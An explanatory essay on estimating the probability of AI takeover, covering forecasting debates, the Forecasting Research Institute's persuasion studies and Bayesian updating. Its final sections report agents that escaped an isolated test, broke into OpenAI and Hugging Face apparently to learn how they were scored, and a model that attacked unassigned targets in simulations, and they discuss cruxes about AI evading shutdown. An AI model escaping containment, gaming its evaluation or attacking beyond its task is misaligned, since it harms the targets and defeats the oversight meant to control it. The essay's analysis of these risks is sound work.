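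In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that many people distrust the case for takeover because it is abstract, and that they would worry much more if they met a very capable AI system in person. If they can already predict that change, they should make some of it now. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster at 0.12% thinks there is a 30% chance of seeing AI systems within ten years that would raise their estimate to 5%. That possibility alone contributes

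0.3 × 5% = 1.5%,

so their estimate should already be at least 1.5%. They could keep the 0.12% by deciding that such systems are much less likely, or that seeing them wouldn't be so alarming after all.

### Whether the numbers carry any information

Some critics think discounting the estimates can't fix the problem. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage, and that averaging many hunches only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who expect doom know little about the fields they expect it to come from, such as biology.

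Averaging helps only with errors that differ from person to person. If a hundred people make independent errors of similar size, the typical error in their average is a tenth as large, but a bias they all share stays the same. Shendruk is right if nobody in the group knows anything relevant, but that is a strong claim about people who build and test the systems, even if they know no biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more carefully that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, but they think none are similar enough to AI. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how many large ones to expect, but nobody has such a theory for technology and government. The third is to use personal judgment, which the forecaster has to back up with a good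 forecasting record.

They argue that even a good track record couldn't show whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the forecasts covered events of all probabilities, it would take around a hundred million of them to tell which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

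These huge numbers arise because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter. Someone who tested the forecasters on nothing but rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, the chance that none of them happens is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so a complete absence of events would already suggest that 1% was too high. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that skill at predicting floods and coups may not carry over to AI takeover. The AI forecasting project that Harford describes partly meets this objection by including losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Those are common enough to check, and a forecaster who is badly wrong about them probably shouldn't be trusted on extinction.

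They also argue that scoring rules encourage high answers. One rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster might choose the top of their range. But some answers that look inflated are correct, because a person's credence should be the average of the risks they consider possible, and a few high risks can pull that average well above the rest.

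Narayanan and Kapoor object that politicians assume estimates of AI existential risk come from a tested method. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and that a stranger's hunch isn't such a reason. But when they republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that being quantitative about forecasts is usually good and that Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. They also denied accusing anyone of trying to mislead.

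They also doubt that the numbers communicate anything. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Harford similarly worries about what even an accurate number leaves out. Planners at a mainframe computer company once forecast world demand for computing power in great detail, but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. An accurate probability of takeover might likewise be of little help to a government that didn't know which kind of takeover to prevent.

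Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining how a catastrophe could actually happen, and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise claims. Carlsmith attempts this with his six premises.

### Probabilities without frequencies

Alexander defends giving probabilities to unique events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a probability is a convenient way of saying how likely someone thinks something is, and that it needn't show how much they know. A person should say 50% for heads on a fair coin, and also for a coin they know is biased without knowing which way, though a few tosses would change only the second answer. “Fairly unlikely” would convey no more knowledge than “10%”, and listeners would disagree more about what it meant.

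Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with this, so the remaining dispute is about what a government should do when the probability estimate is poor. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is no alternative to using rough, contested probabilities when a choice can't be avoided. Engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large set of past launches from which to calculate the risk, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough or the available measures are bad enough.

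In *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander criticised people who say that nobody can predict what AI will do and conclude that it will probably be fine. If the outcome is unpredictable, they have no basis for predicting a good one. Uncertainty doesn't justify a probability of 50% either, because that figure depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who treats takeover and no takeover as equally likely gets 50%, while someone who treats takeover, shared control and human control as equally likely gets 33%.

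A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay applied this argument to their own claims. They wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about probabilities. They also recommended policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. They answered the first point partly by saying that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict freedom, which is a rule for deciding what to do and not evidence about the risk.

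They accept expected-value reasoning, which weighs each outcome by its probability, for some other disasters, but reject it for AI extinction. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they agree that governments spend too little on pandemics, and cite a 2019 report estimating that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Pandemics have happened many times, which supports treating the two risks differently, but a measure that cost as little as pandemic preparation could be worth taking even if takeover were very unlikely. Their objection is much stronger against expensive measures, such as halting AI development, which only a fairly high probability could justify.

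### Giving a range

People who distrust a single number can give a range. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports Amodei's range as 10% to 25%. Unless he explains it, listeners can't tell whether the range means that his opinion varies from day to day, that he considers every figure in it reasonable, or that the risk depends on what companies do.

The formula for doubt can produce a range. Suppose a reader thinks that a sound argument would imply 20%, that any trust between 1% and 50% is reasonable, and that the fallback is somewhere between 0% and 1%. The lowest and highest results are

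0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.2% and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%.

The range is often enough to decide whether a safety rule is justified. If the rule is justified at any probability above 0.05%, the whole range supports it, and if the threshold is 15%, none of the range does. But a threshold of 5% falls inside the range, so the range can't settle the question. The reader could be cautious and use the top of the range, or demand more proof and use the bottom, but either choice has to be based on their values or further evidence.

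Narayanan and Kapoor avoid part of this problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by declining to give probabilities. They recommend doing research to reduce the uncertainty and building resilience, meaning protection that helps across many kinds of disaster. Both appeal to a reader whose estimate spans a wide range of probabilities. But resilience may not be enough if the probability is near the top of that range, because a society can't recover from a permanent loss of control.

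A range is no easier to justify than a single number. A person who can't explain why their answer is 5% rather than 4% will have the same trouble explaining why their range stops at 10.5%. A range can also be too wide to learn from. Evidence that is ten times as likely if takeover is coming as if it isn't would move a range of 0.2–10.5% to about 2–54%. But it would leave a range of 0–100% unchanged, because no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

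Another option is to give a single number and say how firm it is. Narayanan and Kapoor mention work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who separate a probability from the confidence behind it. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the answer. A forecaster could say that takeover has a 3% chance and that a year of research would probably move this to either 0.5% or 15%. Listeners could then check whether the statement is consistent, because the two later figures average 3% only if the forecaster considers the fall about five times as likely as the rise.

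## What happened when the two sides compared their reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has twice had people who disagree about AI risk discuss one carefully defined question at length, and most of the gap between the two sides remained both times. Such a discussion should bring people closer together if they disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments or because they mean different things by "doom".

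### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various threats to humanity and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

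The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters about every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons, but the difference was largest for AI. The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030.

Some readers thought the discussion had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and doubted that a couple of months was enough when they had a dozen other questions to discuss. A participant complained that people commented less as the tournament went on.

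### Eight weeks of argument

The institute responded with a smaller study devoted to AI, which ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in a full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and in a *Risk Analysis* article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

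Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions, usually to be settled by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. The sceptics also read essays that made the case for concern and questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so the study was a more thorough test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned participants could.

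| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but the discussions caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

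By the end, the most worried sceptic put the probability at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%. The sceptics disagreed much more among themselves, with their highest estimate 20,000 times their lowest.

These medians don't show what experts in general believe, because the researchers looked for people below 1% and above 10%. That choice partly determined the size of the gap. The sceptics had also stayed sceptical through the 2022 tournament, so the study probably missed sceptics who change their minds easily.

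### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. If AI systems seized permanent control but left ten million people alive and a large economy running, that would not count as an existential catastrophe.

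A person's probability of AI takeover could therefore be far higher than the figure they gave in the study. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to expect takeover rather than existential catastrophe in some of the futures they considered. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, but otherwise shared the concerned group's views.

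Rosenberg and colleagues checked how much their strict definition of existential catastrophe mattered by also asking both groups for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a 32-fold difference, compared with 167-fold for existential catastrophe at the end of the study. The strict definition therefore increases the ratio between the groups, but they would still disagree widely under a definition that didn't depend on whether a few million people survived.

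### Whether they understood each other

The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement. Critics of the tournament had suggested that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. The researchers tested this explanation first and found moderate evidence against it.

In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the concerned group's summary of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both summaries included the arguments that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics' summary of the case for concern was similarly accurate, and included the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless.

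A concerned participant with the alias Yael gave "Extinction looks conjunctive" as a strong argument for the sceptics and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as a strong argument for her own side. She evidently understood that each side could describe the outcome it thought unlikely as a long chain of steps. Her estimate of 22.9% was still not close to the sceptics' estimates.

People can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, while only one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

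### How the researchers scored a crux

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, they asked for the chance that the event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. They could then work out the chance of catastrophe if it didn't.

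Suppose that Alice puts existential catastrophe (U) at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown (C), and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. For her numbers to be consistent, she must lower her estimate if it doesn't happen, to

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%.

To score the question, the researchers calculated how much Alice should expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty about something with probability p is

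H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The value of the crux is her present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she would have after learning the answer:

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))].

Learning the answer to the question about self-copying AI would be worth 2.1% as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The concerned group's best questions scored similarly.

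Different people found different questions informative. The median score for each participant's own best question was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Someone with an estimate of 25% could get a score like the concerned group's from a question with a 20% chance of a yes, if a yes would lower their estimate to about 6% and a no would raise it to about 30%.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

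A question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together, so the researchers also scored every question for each of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The best question overall was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. It was the most useful crux for 49 of the pairs.

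Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with Yael and a sceptic called Blake.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because she will become much more worried and he will hardly move. They will get closer only if METR doesn't find them. Using a combined probability of 22.2% for the discovery (from the geometric mean of their odds), the expected gap is

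0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

only about one point smaller than today's. The study's own figure is a 5.35% reduction in their disagreement, which it measures on a logarithmic scale.

The reduction is small because Blake and Yael don't disagree very much about whether METR will find the abilities. If both put the chance at 31.5%, the expected gap wouldn't shrink at all. Neither can expect the answer to change their own estimate on average, so Yael's average would stay at 22.9% and Blake's at 0.2%. The gap shrinks on average only because the combined probability is lower than hers:

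(31.5% − 22.2%) × 11.1 points ≈ 1 point,

where 11.1 points is the difference the answer would make to her estimate.

A crux therefore closes much of a gap only if two people strongly disagree about whether the event will happen and at least one of them would greatly change their mind if it did. Flint, a sceptic, gave the METR question a 1% chance of a yes, and Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%. Learning the answer would resolve about 23% of their disagreement. The researchers also invented a pair who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both agree that very rapid economic growth by 2030 would make extinction 90% likely, but they give such growth a 1% and a 44% chance respectively. Learning whether the growth happened would settle almost all of their disagreement.

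Few of the real disagreements were like that one. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would still put existential catastrophe at only 1%, while the median for the concerned group would be 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that different expectations for the years up to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. But they didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, and a combination might change a sceptic's mind more than any single event.

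### What would change each group's mind

The table gives the median answers to five of the questions. The groups started from medians of 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
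| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The researchers think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only for a good reason. A superforecaster who learns that other superforecasters have raised their estimates from 0.4% to 5% can reasonably assume that something alarming has happened. Conformity could also explain the result, but the researchers think that is less likely.

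The groups gave much less weight to each other's authorities. The median sceptic wouldn't move at all if the alignment researchers halved their estimates. Whether the researchers would do so was therefore the question most likely to push the groups further apart. Riley, who started at 30%, would fall to 15% if they did and otherwise rise to about 34%. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would stay there either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the gap between Riley and Claire would probably widen.

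Some popular topics were irrelevant to the median person in both groups. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, whether AI would become a party-political issue, and whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

The exact scores are unreliable because there were so few participants. The researchers asked two versions of a question about AI killing increasing numbers of people in separate events. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the version that took about an hour. The starting estimate was 25%, which is between the two.

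### The next thousand years

The groups agreed more about the long run, which supports the idea that they disagree partly about what happens after 2030. The median forecast that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. So these sceptics did not generally expect AI progress to stop.

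The researchers also asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Severe harm from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The concerned group's medians imply a 40% chance of severe harm within a thousand years, and the sceptics' medians imply 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

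How much agreement this represents depends on the measure. For harm before 2100, the concerned group's figure is less than five times the sceptics', a much smaller ratio than for existential catastrophe. But the gap is larger in percentage points, at 27 rather than 20. The thousand-year figures are also easier to agree on because they combine very different outcomes, including some that involve human misuse of AI and no takeover.

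The groups disagreed most about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100 without a human deliberately using it to do so. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction intentionally at 12% and accidentally at 3%, while the sceptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. For humans using AI to cause extinction, the median was 0.5% in the concerned group and 0.03% among the sceptics.

Participants also said when, if ever, they expected AI to have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Displacement is broader than takeover, because people might choose or welcome it, and some participants didn't consider it a bad outcome. But the answers show how much the 2100 deadline contributes to the sceptics' low figures. Someone could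 put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and still think it likely that AI will eventually displace humans in this sense.

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting more than three centuries to pass between the arrival of powerful AI and AI being in charge. The last few per cent of tasks may be important and very hard to automate, as with self-driving cars. Robots may improve much more slowly than software, and AI may need robots to control physical resources. Companies or governments may decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. The concerned group replied that AI could speed up its own development, and could act in the physical world by bribing or blackmailing people instead of using robots.

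The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. Sceptics argued that such goals are a small fraction of the many an AI could have, and that an AI indifferent to humans might have no reason to kill them. Concerned participants thought that even an AI with limited goals could benefit from gaining power. The sceptics also had more faith in society's response to danger, as did the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises.

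Participants who agreed on how likely an event was could still disagree about what it would mean. The researchers asked how the likelihood of existential catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants thought this growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. There was disagreement within both groups. Some participants took such growth as evidence that people could control very capable AI, while others took it as evidence that dangerous AI was near.

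### Differences that go beyond AI

The last explanation was that the groups have different worldviews. Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreements about AI were often connected to deeper disagreements. The groups started from different base rates and differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps.

The question about a theoretical solution to alignment illustrates the difference in trust. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance. If experts accepted one, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics' median wouldn't change. Many sceptics hadn't based their low estimates on alignment theory, and the concerned group would choose the experts.

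Personality may matter too. The researchers thought the sceptics might be more conscientious, because they spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. The researchers didn't measure either trait, and nobody knows whether people who trust long theoretical arguments are better or worse at forecasting.

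### Field's survey of AI experts

Both groups in the institute's study had read a lot about AI risk, but many people who work on AI have not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

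The respondents' answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that people can always switch off a badly behaved system and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

People in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" (the tendency for survival and resources to be useful for almost any goal) or knew only the name. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

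Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The correlations are compatible with this, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers learn the terms as part of their job. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

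In one part of the survey, Field tested cause and effect by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None had a statistically significant effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the institute's study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates. Unfamiliarity may explain why some experts have never taken the question seriously, but it doesn't explain why well-informed sceptics still put the probability at 0.12%.

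The survey also can't be used to estimate how many experts hold each view, because only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Even the simplest opinions in it are hard to translate into probabilities. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% said those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone could agree with both whether they put the risk at 1% or 10%.

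### No record to judge by

Neither side has a record of forecasting events like an AI takeover. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about world politics that resolve within two years. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions will have answers by the end of 2030, showing which group better predicted several years of AI development. The institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in the groups' forecasts for 2100. Both groups already expected powerful AI this century, so the group that better predicts what AI will be able to do in 2030 could still be worse at judging whether people will keep control of it.

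The AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock is also involved, may build up a record sooner. Harford reports that they give an 8.5% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050, compared with under 5% for one caused by AI. Those figures don't support either group, because they cover a shorter period and a disaster that most of humanity would survive. The AI forecasters also learned from human writing, which includes both sides' arguments, so their forecasts aren't independent of the dispute.

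## How the same new evidence moves different people

Since the two groups of forecasters gave their final estimates in 2023, AI systems have become far more capable, and some have escaped from their test environments and attacked real companies. Many worried people and many sceptics think these same events support their view. How much someone should change their estimate depends on what it was before and on how much more likely the evidence is if a takeover is coming than if it isn't.

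### Updating in odds

A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance of takeover is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, E, is the chance of seeing it if a takeover is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if not. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × P(E | takeover) / P(E | no takeover).

Suppose that some evidence is ten times as likely if a takeover is coming. A person at 20% goes from odds of 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 / 3.5 ≈ 71%. A person at 0.12% goes from odds of about 0.0012 to 0.012, or 1.2%. (The two groups' medians of 20% and 0.12% were for existential catastrophe by 2100, which is narrower than takeover, but the arithmetic is the same.)

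These two people agree completely about the evidence, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The worried person's odds are still 208 times the sceptic's, as they were before the evidence.

| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic, from 0.12% | Worried person, from 20% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
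| 100 | 10.7% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |

Very strong evidence for takeover eventually brings the sceptic and the worried person closer together, because the worried person's probability can't rise much further once it is near 100%. Three pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten each combine to a ratio of 1,000 only if they are independent. An incident report, a second report on the same incident and a week of headlines about both are mostly one piece of evidence. A sceptic who counted them as three would go to 55%, rather than the 1.2% they would reach by counting them as one.

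### What counts as a surprise

People rarely agree on the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than another. In 2022 a group of researchers and writers argued by email about the language model GPT-3. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that the psychologist Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus and others were more impressed by its blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 gave plenty of examples of both, so each side could get the ratio it expected by choosing which outputs to count.

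Evidence also carries little information if it would probably have turned up anyway. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the warnings Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave in September 2026 were not new, because Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists earlier departures, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in 2024. Suppose a reader thought a resignation like Coxon's was 90% likely in 2026 if a takeover was coming and 85% likely if not. The ratio is 1.06, which raises a 20% estimate to 21%. Someone who hadn't known that AI researchers worried about extinction could reasonably move further, because they would also be learning about the older evidence.

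If an event would raise a person's estimate, its absence has to lower it. Suppose someone puts the probability of takeover at 20%, and thinks a serious AI incident has a 60% chance in a given year if a takeover is coming and a 30% chance if not. An incident doubles their odds and takes them to 33%. A quiet year multiplies their odds by 40% / 70% ≈ 0.57 and takes them down to 12.5%. Pessimists break this rule if they treat incidents as proof of danger and quiet years as proof that the AI is hiding, and sceptics break it if they find quiet years reassuring but dismiss every incident as an ordinary bug.

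### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a large number of agents in a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the agents got out, worked together in ways OpenAI had not anticipated, and broke into OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

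The worried reading is that AI systems did what people had warned they would do, but those warnings were mostly about more capable systems. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superintelligent AI, meaning systems that substantially surpass humans in every capacity, would very likely pursue the wrong goals. The 2026 agents were not superintelligent. Their behaviour loosely fits the prediction, since nobody wanted them to attack another company over a test score, but it can't confirm the part about superintelligence.

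Alexander had been more specific about current systems only weeks earlier, when he published his odds step by step in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He noted that many AI systems already cheated or found unintended ways to score well, and took this as a sign that alignment problems would begin early. The break-in fits that expectation well. But he also described existing failures as "bizarre and uncoordinated", and one of his reasons for optimism was that language models seemed "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". A break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents fits neither description well, so it should have made him somewhat more worried than he was in June.

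On the sceptical reading, the break-in was a fault that people found and corrected. People did stop the agents, and nobody permanently lost control. But if AI faults are ordinary, a developer should usually notice them in its own systems, and Singal reports that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face got in touch. According to OpenAI's own account, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered about a week later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible.

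Other sceptics had made no prediction that the break-in could contradict. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which appeared before the August reports, treats machines escaping human control as a science-fiction trope, but it is about runaway superintelligence rather than agents cheating on a test. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk asked the technologist directly about the incident, and Kaplan still ranked extinction by AI alongside the chance that aliens land tomorrow. Kaplan could accept a high likelihood ratio and his estimate would barely change in absolute terms. If he started at one in a million, evidence ten times as likely under takeover would leave him at one in 100,000.

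Much of the disagreement comes from treating the incident as a single fact. The agents' misbehaviour is evidence about whether developers will build misaligned systems and miss the signs, while the recovery is evidence about whether humans can stop such systems. Suppose a reader who starts with a 20% probability of takeover thinks the misbehaviour was three times as likely if a takeover is coming as if one is not, and the recovery, given the misbehaviour, half as likely. The combined ratio is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which raises the probability to 27%. Counting only the misbehaviour would raise it to 43%, and counting only the recovery would lower it to 11%.

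The break-in could also change the risk itself by frightening people into acting. In June, Alexander defined a "warning shot" as an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as terrorism did after the September 11 attacks or Covid did in March 2020. He gave a 50% chance of one before the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that tried to eliminate them. The break-in alone probably doesn't meet his definition. The wider public became alarmed only in September, after Coxon resigned. Noahpinion leaves open whether the cause was the break-in, a mathematical breakthrough or the general improvement in AI.

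In response, Dario Amodei called for slower progress and OpenAI decided not to release its latest model. Alexander estimates that p(doom) is 20 percentage points lower with an excellent, well-funded alignment team than with a neglected one, so a reaction that improved safety work could outweigh the bad news that caused it. A reader can therefore conclude that alignment is harder than they thought and still lower their estimate of the probability of takeover.

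### The 2023 crux so far

The most useful crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. METR's August report describes real agents that escaped from isolation and coordinated an attack. In September the UK AI Security Institute reported on a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its assignment unprompted in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

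Neither result meets the question's terms. The British tests were simulations, and the question is about behavior in the wild. The July agents did act in the wild, but a successful break-in does not show that they could copy themselves, support themselves and stay out of reach of a company trying to shut them down.

The results should still affect how likely people think a yes is by 2030. In 2023 the median sceptic gave it a 1% chance, and would have gone from 0.1% to 1% on existential catastrophe if it happened. To be consistent, such a sceptic must expect to end up at about 0.09% if it doesn't. Suppose the events of 2026 persuade them that a yes now has a 20% chance. Their estimate of catastrophe should already be

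0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.09% ≈ 0.27%,

nearly three times what it was, four years before the question closes. The median for the concerned group was 25% with or without a yes, so by their own answers the same news should hardly move a typical member.

### How the forecasts have fared

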